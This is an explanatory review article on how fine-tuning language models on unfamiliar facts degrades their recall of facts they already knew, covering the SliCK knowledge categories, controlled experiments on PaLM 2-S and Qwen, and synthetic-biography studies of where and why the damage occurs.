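# Interference with existing knowledge when language models are fine-tuned on new facts

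## How interference is defined and measured

When a language model learns new facts through fine-tuning, it often gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. Interference is this loss of accuracy on facts the model knew before fine-tuning, when it results from learning the new ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that places Milan in Italy. Its developers fine-tune it on the locations of unfamiliar towns, and the training data places one of them, Bergadena (a name made up from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena), in Greece. Afterwards the model places Milan in Greece too, even though the new data never mentioned Milan. The definition does not specify why learning new facts has this effect, and published explanations conflict.

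A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers they want. One pass through that set is an epoch, and a model may need many epochs to learn new facts.

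A model answers a question by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token and choosing one. In greedy decoding, the model always chooses the most probable token, so a given prompt has one fixed answer. The model can instead sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it chooses less likely ones. Greedy decoding corresponds to temperature 0.

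Most experiments on interference use closed-book question answering, in which the model has to answer from its parameters alone, without any documents. This keeps the measurement simple because the answers are short, a program can mark them right or wrong, and errors cannot come from a misleading document.

### Sorting facts with SliCK

Measuring interference requires knowing which facts the model knew before fine-tuning, and these cannot be read directly from its parameters. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, identified them by asking the model each question many times. Several later studies have adapted this procedure, called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Gekhman and colleagues ran it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. The questions came from EntityQuestions,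 a dataset of short questions built from entries in the Wikidata database. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, such as Paris to France through "located in".

For each question the procedure goes as follows:

1. Build 10 prompts. Each one opens with four other questions and their correct answers, chosen at random from the same relation, so a question about where a town lies follows four more about where places lie. The examples show the model what form an answer should take.
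2. Record the greedy answer to each prompt, which gives 10 answers.
3. Sample 16 further answers to each prompt at temperature 0.5, which gives 160 more and brings the total to 170.
4. Mark an answer correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.
5. Compute two fractions. P(T=0) is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and P(T>0) is the share of the 160 sampled answers that are correct.

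The two fractions then fix the category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct: P(T=0) = 1 | no condition |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong: 0 < P(T=0) < 1 | no condition |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct: P(T=0) = 0 | at least one correct: P(T>0) > 0 |
| Unknown | none correct: P(T=0) = 0 | none correct: P(T>0) = 0 |

In an example with made-up numbers, the question is which country Cuneo is in, and the reference answer is Italy. The greedy answer is Italy under seven of the ten prompts, Spain under two and France under one, so P(T=0) is 7/10 = 0.7. Of the 160 sampled answers, 104 are Italy, so P(T>0) is 104/160 = 0.65. The fact is MaybeKnown because its greedy score is strictly between 0 and 1, regardless of the sampled answers. If all ten greedy answers had been wrong, a single correct sample would have made the fact WeaklyKnown,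 and it would have been Unknown only if all 160 samples had been wrong too.

For PaLM 2-S, 24% of the facts in EntityQuestions were labeled HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues checked these labels in two ways. Because exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, they read 100 answers that the program had marked wrong. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. They also tested fine-tuned models on questions labeled Unknown. If the label is right, a model should keep failing these questions, since the training data doesn't contain the answers. Accuracy on them never rose above 3.2%. It was higher when fewer than 10 prompts per question were used for labeling, which suggests that facts the model did have were then being mislabeled as Unknown.

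### Three sets of facts and a control

With the labels in hand, Kaplan and colleagues split the facts three ways.

- Known facts in the training data (8,000 of them, all HighlyKnown) measure learning of the task. The model already has these facts, so any improvement on them reflects practice with the question format.
- Unknown facts in the training data (another 8,000) measure learning of new facts. Accuracy on them starts near zero and rises as the model fits them, meaning that it comes to give the training answer.
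- Held-out known facts, which are HighlyKnown and never appear in training, measure interference.

The design works because the facts are isolated from each other. Learning that one town is in Greece gives a model no good reason to change its answer about where another town is, so a drop on the held-out facts is damage rather than a sensible revision. Kaplan and colleagues left MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts out of their main experiments to rule out shaky prior knowledge as the cause of a decline. This narrowed the sample to four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, the language of a work and a work's country of origin. The results probably also understate the problem for ordinary knowledge, because MaybeKnown facts suffered more than HighlyKnown ones in the same study.

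Interference is then a subtraction:

interference = baseline accuracy on held-out known facts − accuracy on the same facts after the model has learned the new ones

Interference is measured in percentage points (pp), and its size depends on the baseline. In Kaplan and colleagues' main run, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% early in training and ended at 78%, a loss of 15 pp from the peak. The final accuracy was also roughly 13 pp below the accuracy before fine-tuning and about 18 pp below that of a model trained only on known facts. All three baselines are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to compare one study's loss from the peak with another's loss from the starting point.

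Gekhman and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the whole test set, including Unknown questions. They reason that no subject or object appears in both the training and the test data, so questions that were Unknown before fine-tuning stay Unknown, and any gap between two fine-tuned models must come mostly from facts the original model knew. The argument seems sound, but including Unknown questions makes the measured drop smaller. About a third of the test questions are Unknown, and a model that always fails them has no accuracy to lose on them, so a drop of 10 pp on the full set corresponds to roughly 15 pp on the known facts alone.

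A drop in accuracy on held-out facts can have causes other than the new facts. Fifty epochs on a narrow question format might do harm whatever the questions contain. And if the training set has a fixed size, every unknown fact replaces a known one, so a model that sees more unknown facts also gets less practice at retrieving what it knows. To control for both, researchers repeat the run with the unknown facts removed. Where a mixture was 25% unknown, Gekhman and colleagues trained a second model on the remaining 75%. If accuracy on the held-out facts stays up in this known-only control and falls in the full run, the new facts caused the drop. Kaplan and colleagues saw that pattern, with accuracy in the control holding steady throughout training.

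The control isn't perfectly matched, since deleting half of the data also halves the number of updates in each epoch. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoid this by replacing known facts with unknown ones instead of deleting anything. They can do so because they choose what the model knows. Their facts are about invented people, and they teach the model about some of these people in an extra round of pre-training and hold back others. Facts about a third group are included in the extra pre-training but not in the fine-tuning data, and serve as the held-out known facts.

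### How firm the word "known" is

Papers on this subject usually call the errors hallucinations. The term can mislead because, in its wider use, it covers any false statement a model produces, including a made-up birthplace for someone the model never had any information about. A model that invents such a birthplace hasn't lost any knowledge. Its overall hallucination rate can also rise without any interference, for example because it now guesses where it used to say "I don't know". Two groups therefore use narrower senses that match interference. Gekhman and colleagues specify hallucinations with respect to pre-existing knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues restrict the word to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

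Both also depend on an estimate of whether the model knew the fact, and studies make that estimate differently. Kaplan and colleagues run each question 20 times with three examples per prompt, whereas the original procedure used 10 prompts with four examples each. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 samples at temperature 0.5 and classifies a fact as HighlyKnown if 28 are correct. Under the original rule, those 28 correct answers would show only that the fact isn't Unknown, because greedy answers determine which of the other categories it belongs to.

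Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, merge the categories into three (HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and Unknown) and measure interference by counting the facts that drop to a lower category. A fact is HighlyKnown only if the model gets it right under every prompt, so a single new mistake moves it down. The count can therefore pick up early signs of damage that a single accuracy figure would miss, but it is also sensitive to chance.

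SliCK varies the examples in the prompt but always asks a question in the same words and direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is stricter in this respect, counting a fact as known only if most of the model's answers to each of four questions are correct. Two of the questions ask for the object and two ask for the subject. A model might reliably say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. SliCK could label this fact HighlyKnown, while Calderon and colleagues would say that the model doesn't know it.

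Mistakes in the Unknown category are harder to catch. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three mid-sized models about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The 170 samples used to label a fact Unknown can also miss a fact that has left a trace inside the model, so some of the supposedly new facts in these experiments are probably old ones that the model couldn't produce.

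The opposite error, counting a good guess as knowledge, is also possible. *Inside-Out* deliberately used relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. The relations in Kaplan and colleagues' study are easier to guess, since the look of a place name often suggests the country. Some of their HighlyKnown facts may therefore have been good guesses.

Mislabelled facts don't invalidate the measurement, because the full run and its control use the same labels, so the errors should affect both. But they do make 100% the wrong baseline. Even the model that Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts answered just 96% of the held-out questions correctly, though all of them were labelled HighlyKnown.

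### Four candidate explanations

Kaplan and colleagues test whether interference comes from overwriting, a lack of storage capacity or a habit of guessing. They also raise failed recall as a possible cause.

- Overwriting of similar entities: learning a new fact changes parts of the network that also serve known entities with similar internal representations, so the update for Bergadena spills over onto Milan. This predicts losses concentrated on entities that resemble the new ones, and hardly any loss when the new names resemble nothing the model knows.
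- Lack of storage room: a model can hold only so many facts, and near the limit new ones push out old ones. This predicts losses spread broadly over everything the model knows, which grow with the number of new facts whatever the new entities are called.
- A learned habit of guessing: training on unknown facts rewards the model for giving answers that have no basis in what it knows, and the habit carries over to questions it could have answered properly. This predicts similar losses whenever the training data contains unknown facts, whatever their names, and on unrelated kinds of question as well.
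- Failed recall: the old fact is still in the parameters, but the question no longer brings it out. This predicts that lost answers can come back without anyone teaching them again, for instance through a different prompt, some reasoning before the answer, or a little more training on other known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured a habit of guessing as the explanation, because the harm extended to relations that were not in the training data. Dang and colleagues instead point to weaker attention to the name in the question, which would be one way for recall to fail.

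Failed recall is compatible with any of the others because it describes what happened to the fact and gives little information about the cause. Kaplan and colleagues accept, for example, that overwriting might corrupt the route from "Milan" to "Italy" but leave the association itself intact. Accuracy on held-out known facts can't distinguish an erased fact from an unreachable one, since both produce a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore counted the two together and left separating them to later work.

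## Fine-tuning on real facts with varying shares of unknown ones

By 2023 several researchers had conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S many times, using datasets of the same size with different shares of Unknown facts.

The questions came from 12 of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions, picked at random. They ask, for instance, where a place is, where a person was born or which label represents a musician. Every dataset had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations, whatever its share of unknown facts. This matters because PaLM 2-S answers questions about some relations far more reliably than others. Of the available training questions, 56% of those asking which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, compared with 5% of those asking where a person was born. If the mix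 had been left to chance, datasets with more unknown facts would also have had more birthplace questions.

Gekhman and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data). By then the model gave the training answer to every question in its dataset, which they call convergence. They compare this with early stopping, which keeps the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set. That epoch came after 5 to 10 passes. They also tried learning rates (which set the size of each parameter update) ten times higher and ten times lower, and reached the same conclusions.

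### Early stopping against convergence

Models trained on a larger share of unknown facts had lower test accuracy, however long training lasted. This could reflect less practice with known facts, so for each mixture, Gekhman and colleagues also trained a control model on only the known facts.

At early stopping, models trained on the full datasets and on their controls had almost identical accuracy. The unknown facts had little effect up to that point, so the mixtures with more of them must have scored lower because they contained fewer known facts. At convergence, models trained on the full datasets did clearly worse than their controls, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of unknown facts. The controls' accuracy hardly changed between early stopping and convergence, so long training alone can't be the main cause of the lower accuracy.

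The harm comes late because the model fits the known facts before the unknown ones. In every mixture, the model at early stopping had fitted most of the known facts in its training data and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. One would expect this order, because the right answer to a known question already has a fair probability, and a small adjustment is enough to make the model produce it. For an unknown question, the model has to form an association between a name and an answer, which takes many more passes.

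The share of training data that consists of unknown facts is different from the share that consists of unknown facts the model has fitted. If half of a dataset is unknown, the first share is 50% at every epoch, while the second may be 3% after five epochs (a made-up figure for illustration) and 50% after fifty. Interference depends on the second share, so a developer who reports only the first leaves out most of what determines the damage.

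Early stopping therefore protects the old facts largely because the model hasn't learned the new ones yet, so it is suitable for teaching a format or a style but not for teaching the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well when developers fine-tune on many tasks at once, since the best stopping point can differ between tasks. In their experiments, filtering out the unknown facts or relabelling them "I don't know" also reduced the late decline.

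### Estimating the damage per fact

Gekhman and colleagues put numbers on this with a linear regression. After each epoch of each run, they recorded test accuracy along with how many known and unknown training facts the model had fitted. The best-fitting line was

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the number of known facts fitted divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same for unknown facts. Accuracy is in percent. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), though successive epochs of one run aren't independent observations, so the fit is probably less certain than that figure suggests.

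According to the formula, fitting a dataset made up only of unknown facts lowers test accuracy by 8.3 percentage points (pp) compared with having fitted nothing. The drop is closer to 12 pp if the Unknown third of the test questions is left out. Replacing a fully fitted known dataset with a fully fitted unknown one lowers accuracy on the whole test set by 7.3 + 8.3 = 15.6 pp. Nearly half of that drop is the lost benefit of fitting known facts, and the rest is harm from fitting unknown ones.

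We can check the formula against three models trained to convergence. These models have fitted every training fact, and U equals the share of unknown facts in the data. For the dataset with only unknown facts, K is 0 and U is 1, which gives 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6. For the half-and-half dataset, K and U are both 0.5, which gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4. The third dataset has the natural mix of EntityQuestions, about 36% unknown.

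| Training data | U | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 0.36 | 38.6% | 41.8% | +3.2 pp |
| Half known, half unknown | 0.50 | 36.4% | 38.8% | +2.4 pp |
| All unknown | 1.00 | 28.6% | 25.8% | −2.8 pp |

The formula's errors are small but systematic. It underestimates accuracy after fine-tuning on the two mixed datasets and overestimates it after fine-tuning on the one with only unknown facts. A steeper straight line wouldn't fix this, because the line through the last two observed values would reach 51.8% with no unknown facts, while the best model trained on a single category of fact reached only 43.6%. Accuracy therefore seems to fall slowly at low shares of unknown facts and faster at high ones.

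The drop in accuracy from early stopping to convergence also suggests that the effect is not strictly linear. In the half-and-half run, accuracy fell 4.2 pp, from 43.0% to 38.8%, as the model fitted most of its roughly 3,070 unknown facts. In the all-unknown run, which had 6,142, it fell 11.7 pp, from 37.5% to 25.8%. With twice as many unknown facts, the drop was almost three times as large. Either the harm accelerates as unknown facts are added, or known facts in the training data offer some protection, which the all-unknown run lacked. Dang and colleagues, working mainly with invented people, also found a gradual decline that became sharp once unknown facts dominated, and they report a similar result on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues' linear description of the effect is therefore best taken as a good approximation over the middle of the range.

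### Relations absent from training

Gekhman and colleagues kept seven relations out of training to see how far the damage spread. The seven cover who owns, founded, created, performed or wrote something, what language it was written in and which company makes it. The researchers had discarded five other relations because they were too close to the training data. One was a person's place of death, which may draw on the same knowledge as place of birth.

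The regression for these questions was

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U

with an R² of 0.95. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model worse at saying who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts is a little over a third of the one for trained relations. The two test sets have similar proportions of HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, so their make-up doesn't explain the difference. The largest drops, apparently counted from models trained without unknown facts, were 6 pp on unseen relations and 14 pp on trained ones.

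The benefit of known facts also shrinks, from 7.3 to 3.2. Both the benefit of practice and the damage seem partly specific to the kind of question and partly general. Gekhman and colleagues took the general part as a sign of a guessing habit, but a new relation can involve a familiar kind of entity. Several of the unseen relations concern books, songs and other works, and the training data also included questions about which country a work came from.

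### Which facts the model loses

An average over the whole test set doesn't show whether the model is losing things it knew well or things it barely knew, so Gekhman and colleagues trained five more models, one on each SliCK category and one on the natural mix, again with 6,142 questions each. They scored each model separately on the four categories of test question. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, first at early stopping and then at convergence.

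| Trained on | Whole test set | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
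| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

With Unknown-only training, HighlyKnown accuracy fell 39.8 pp, from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at convergence, even though the original model had got these facts right under every prompt. HighlyKnown questions make up 2,464 of the 10,481 in the test set, so the model lost about 980 correct answers on them. It lost another 440 or so on MaybeKnown questions and gained about 200 on WeaklyKnown and Unknown ones. Roughly 70% of the lost answers were therefore on HighlyKnown facts, which shows that the damage isn't confined to facts the model already knew poorly.

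The gains on WeaklyKnown questions may come from training the model to move away from its first answer, the one that greedy decoding gives, though the study doesn't test this. Before fine-tuning, the first answer was wrong for every WeaklyKnown or Unknown training fact, so training only on these facts rewards the model for changing it. That would hurt on HighlyKnown questions, where the first answer is right, and help a little on WeaklyKnown ones, where it is wrong. The table fits this explanation quite well, since the two datasets that did the most damage to HighlyKnown facts also roughly doubled accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones between early stopping and convergence. Training on similar questions may also simply have taught the model to answer at the right level of detail. For example, when asked where a place called Benedict is, the original model answered with US states such as Louisiana,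 while the reference answer is Hubbard County.

### Why MaybeKnown facts made the best training data

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy at early stopping than training on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knows best (43.6% against 40.5%). About four fifths of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, and most of the rest came from WeaklyKnown ones. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was only slightly lower, at 98.4% instead of 98.7%.

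Training on MaybeKnown facts gives the model practice at recalling answers it gets right only some of the time, and this practice carries over to other MaybeKnown facts. HighlyKnown facts give little such practice because the model already gets them right every time, while WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts mostly require memorisation. Of the five training conditions, only MaybeKnown showed no significant drop in accuracy on the whole test set between early stopping and convergence.

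The training data doesn't need to consist entirely of MaybeKnown facts. The natural mix, about a quarter of which is MaybeKnown, matched the all-MaybeKnown set at early stopping, with 43.5% accuracy. It fell behind only with further training, probably because the model went on to fit its WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison on five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models. They sorted location questions from EntityQuestions into five levels by how often the original model completed the fact correctly, then fine-tuned on one level at a time for a single epoch. LLaMA-3-8B answered 83.5% of the best-known test questions correctly after training on 1,920 facts it had never completed correctly, and 93.2% after training on best-known facts. For LLaMA-3-70B, the figures were 72.1% and 89.8%.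 Training on facts from the middle of the range again gave the best overall result. Averaged equally across the five test levels, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, compared with 53.9% after training on best-known facts and 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly.

This supports the single-category results, though the cause is somewhat uncertain. Each dataset contains only one level, so there is no run with the never-answered facts filtered out and the known ones left in. The 9.7 pp gap between 83.5% and 93.2% could therefore be partly due to a lack of practice with known facts. One pass through the data was probably too short to fit most of the never-answered facts, which makes this explanation more likely.

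Gekhman and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the share of unknown facts from the effect of their number, because the two always rise together in a dataset of fixed size. Ye and colleagues' study helps here because it held the share at 100% and varied the number. LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy was 8.9 pp lower after training on 1,920 never-answered facts than after training on 240. The number evidently matters even when the share is constant, although the larger dataset also meant eight times as many updates.

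### A replication on Qwen 2.5-1.5B

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, partly because sorting the facts took more than 15 million model calls, and they left open whether other models would behave the same way. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the core of the experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. They fixed the mixture at 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, so they replicated the effect but didn't test how it varies with the share of Unknown facts. They also used a learning rate five times higher and updated the model after every 16 examples instead of every 128.

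Training went through the same two stages. The model learned the question format in the first one or two epochs, when held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. By the end, it had learned about 95% of them. A control trained only on known facts ended with held-out accuracy near 96%.

A developer who trains past the best epoch loses 15 pp from the peak. Including the new facts at all leaves the full run 18 pp below the control. This gap is larger than the loss from the peak because the control ended above the full run's peak.

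The decline also levelled off once the model had fit the unknown facts, and further passes through the same questions did little more harm. This suggests that the damage comes from changes in the model as it fits those facts, rather than from mere exposure to unfamiliar questions.

A loss of 15 pp is much larger than that of PaLM 2-S on its own half-and-half mixture. Between early stopping and convergence, PaLM 2-S lost 4.2 pp on the whole test set, or roughly 6 pp on the questions it knew. Kaplan and colleagues' model was smaller, had more than twice as many new facts to fit and was trained with larger update steps. Any of these could explain the larger loss, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which does. Model size can't fully explain it, since the 7B and 8B models that Kaplan and colleagues also tested went through the same two stages.

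The two experiments are strong evidence that learning new facts causes the loss of accuracy on old ones. In both, this accuracy fell when the model fitted the new facts and stayed up when the researchers removed them. The effect appeared in models from different companies, with different learning rates and selections of relations.

### Facts the model held less firmly

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked held-out facts that the model had known less well. MaybeKnown accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, from about 64% before fine-tuning to 43%, while HighlyKnown accuracy fell by about 13 points from the same starting point. They suggest that the model encodes MaybeKnown facts less robustly, so a disturbance too small to affect a well-known fact can make the model answer incorrectly.

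The comparison depends on the baseline, though. In the known-only control, MaybeKnown accuracy also fell, to about 60%, so some of its 21 pp drop has nothing to do with new facts. HighlyKnown accuracy rose slightly in the control. Measured from the control, the two groups lost nearly the same amount, about 17 pp for MaybeKnown facts and 18 pp for HighlyKnown ones. MaybeKnown facts were still more fragile in proportion, because the full run lost about 28% of the MaybeKnown answers that the control got right and only about 19% of the HighlyKnown ones.

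The results from PaLM 2-S suggest that weakly held facts are more vulnerable than strongly held ones only when the training data is mixed. With the natural mix, MaybeKnown facts lost 5.9 pp between early stopping and convergence, compared with 2.5 pp for HighlyKnown facts, which is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' results. With only unknown facts in the training data, the order reversed, and HighlyKnown facts lost 39.8 pp compared with 16.3 pp for MaybeKnown facts. A likely reason is that HighlyKnown facts in the training data protect other HighlyKnown facts. They made up half of Kaplan and colleagues' mixture and about a quarter of the natural mix, but the Unknown-only dataset had none.

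The model answered about 15% to 17% of WeaklyKnown facts correctly before fine-tuning and about 14% after the full run. In the known-only control, accuracy on these facts dropped to 4% or 5% and stayed there, so training on well-known facts alone was the worst option for the facts the model knew least. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works for answers that are easy to recall, at the expense of those that are harder to recall. Results from PaLM 2-S give some support, because training only on HighlyKnown facts led to the lowest WeaklyKnown accuracy at convergence of any dataset, 8.5%.

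WeaklyKnown facts made up only 5.3% of Kaplan and colleagues' 3,530 development questions, or about 190, so the full run and the control differ by fewer than 20 questions. If the result holds up, it complicates the advice to filter out unknown facts. The known-only control shows what happens without new facts, but the model still lost some WeaklyKnown answers in it. That loss isn't interference, since the model wasn't learning anything new.

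### What real facts can't separate

These results don't show why learning new facts damages existing knowledge, because the real facts a model doesn't know differ from the ones it knows in several ways at once. They tend to concern more obscure entities, whose names often look like familiar names of the same kind. Their answers contradict what the model would have said, and they take more training to fit. Each of the main explanations can therefore account for a loss of existing knowledge that grows as the model fits more new facts.

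Gekhman and colleagues used real facts. They considered invented ones, which would have given them more control, but decided against them for two reasons. First, facts in which both the entity and the answer are invented represent only a small part of what models encounter in practice, because most new facts concern an entity the model has learned at least something about. For example, it may have learned that there is a person called Barack Obama but not where he was born. Second, if the researchers attached a false answer to a real entity, such as London as Obama's birthplace, a model that had already learned the right birthplace would be revising an old fact instead of learning a new one. The drawbacks of real facts are that the researchers can't choose what the new entities are called and have to estimate which facts the model has already learned.

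## Experiments with invented people

When researchers invent a person, they can be sure that a model has never been trained on that person's birthplace. If they then add the birthplace to the training data, they also know how often the model has been trained on it. SliCK can only estimate whether a real fact was new to the model.

Most of this work uses synthetic biographies, a format that Allen-Zhu and Li published in 2023. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted it to track what a model knows throughout training. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program draws each attribute independently, so none can be inferred from another. In Allen-Zhu and Li's version, a person's city was linked to their employer. Zucchet and colleagues removed the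 link because it let a model name the right city without having stored it.

A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. Each attribute has 25 wordings. For each person, 20 can appear in training and the other five are kept for testing, so the model can't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. The name and the attribute always come before the answer, so the researchers can test a fact by checking how the model completes the sentence. They count a completion as correct only if every token of the answer is right.

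### A collapse before much new learning

Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer (the standard design for language models) from scratch on biographies of 64,000 people. The model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They then fine-tuned it on new people only. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred updates, before the model had learned much about the new ones.

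The collapse was deeper when there were more new people. With longer training, the model learned about them, and its performance on the original people partly recovered even though they no longer appeared in the data. At the low point, the probabilities it gave to the right answers were on average about as poor as those of a model that has learned which answers are possible but nothing about any individual. Even then, it got some answers right. Both results are possible together because high confidence in wrong answers about many people can make the average this poor even if the model retains facts about others.

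Another experiment suggests that the collapse depends on the people being new. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. It learned the facts about these 8,000 well but got only about half right for the other 120,000. Fine-tuning it on the less frequent group raised accuracy on that group to nearly 70%, with no sudden drop. This is a useful control because the model was still learning many facts it had previously got wrong.

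Zucchet and colleagues tested replay, which means mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, with 4,000 new people. It helped the model recover but didn't prevent the damage. They are inconsistent about its early effect, writing in the main text that replay partly softens the initial collapse but in a figure caption that it reduces only the final loss. Replay can also take up much of the training. If the 64,000 old people and 4,000 new ones were all equally likely to be drawn, 94% of the biographies would be about old people.

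These results come from one small model, and most of the experiments used a single random seed, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact size of any drop.

### Where in the network the damage happens

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers draw information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weight the model gives each one. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research found that they work somewhat like a lookup table from names to facts. Fine-tuning could therefore stop the attention layers from drawing information from the name, or it could leave that step working but make the feed-forward layers retrieve the wrong fact.

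Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention weights barely changed while performance collapsed. They then built a network with no attention and a single hidden layer of 256 neurons. It learned to match each of 8,192 random vectors, which stood in for names, with one of 30 answers. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it reproduced the main features of the collapse, including the partial benefit from replay. A feed-forward layer can therefore produce the effect without attention. This doesn't show that feed-forward layers are responsible in the full transformer, since two different networks can fail in similar ways.

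Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), including Zucchet, tested more directly where the interference arises in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They found that fine-tuning shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction. They then took a transformer at its lowest point and restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. The feed-forward weights accounted for 46% of the shift. The attention weights that determine what information is passed on accounted for 47%, and those that determine which tokens the model attends to accounted for only 3%. Zucchet and colleagues seem to have been right that the model still attends to the right tokens, but feed-forward layers explain only about half of the shift.

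### Why the loss comes early

In the experiments with real facts, PaLM 2-S lost existing knowledge late in training. Even when it trained only on unknown facts, it still answered nearly all HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, after roughly 240 to 480 updates. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, recall of existing knowledge had already collapsed after a similar number of updates, though the size of an update differs between the two experiments.

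Model size doesn't explain the difference. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters pre-trained on ordinary text, on 250 invented people. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of the real facts used to measure the loss. After 80 updates, it recalled 28% and had learned only 3% of the new facts. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, whose loss came late in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, is only slightly larger.

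Leaving known facts out of the fine-tuning data isn't enough to cause an early collapse either. The PaLM 2-S run on unknown facts shows this, and so does a second OLMo run, which used new facts about the manufacturers of real products and again included no old facts. After 80 updates, the OLMo model had learned 46% of the new facts and still recalled 73% of the old ones. After 400, it had learned all of the new facts, and its recall of the old ones had fallen to 55%.

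A high learning rate can make an early collapse worse, but it doesn't seem to cause it. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, halving the learning rate left only a shallow dip. But the low point came at a similar stage of learning each time, when the model recalled 23% to 33% of the new facts, whether that took 20 updates or 56. OLMo also collapsed at a third of the learning rate that Zucchet and colleagues used.

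Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse in recall to the answers to the new facts. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half and trained a transformer on 2,000 people with answers from the first half and 2,000 with answers from the second. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group fell to 53% after 30 updates, returned to 93%, and then slowly declined to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 updates.

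They account for this with a simple memory model, in which a vector represents each question. All the vectors share a common component, since questions about different people have much in common, and each also has a component of its own. If α is the strength of the common component, then early in fine-tuning

rate of change of each old fact's representation ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Here the error is a vector, and training moves the representations against it. If all the new answers are in one half, the errors point in similar directions and their average is large, so every old fact shifts towards that half. If the new answers are spread over both halves, the errors mostly cancel out. The shift is also faster than learning individual facts, because a new fact's own error affects its representation with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In Palit and colleagues'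 simulations, α is 0.5 and n is 128, so what the new facts have in common has 64 times the weight of what is particular to one of them.

According to this account, the collapse hides the old facts without erasing them. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the transformer's output scores, recall at the low point rose from 53% to 99%. Training itself can partly reverse the shift. The network rescales its representations to a fixed length, so a large common component shrinks the components that distinguish one fact from another. The model needs those components to get the new facts right, and the shift gets smaller once it has learned the new facts.

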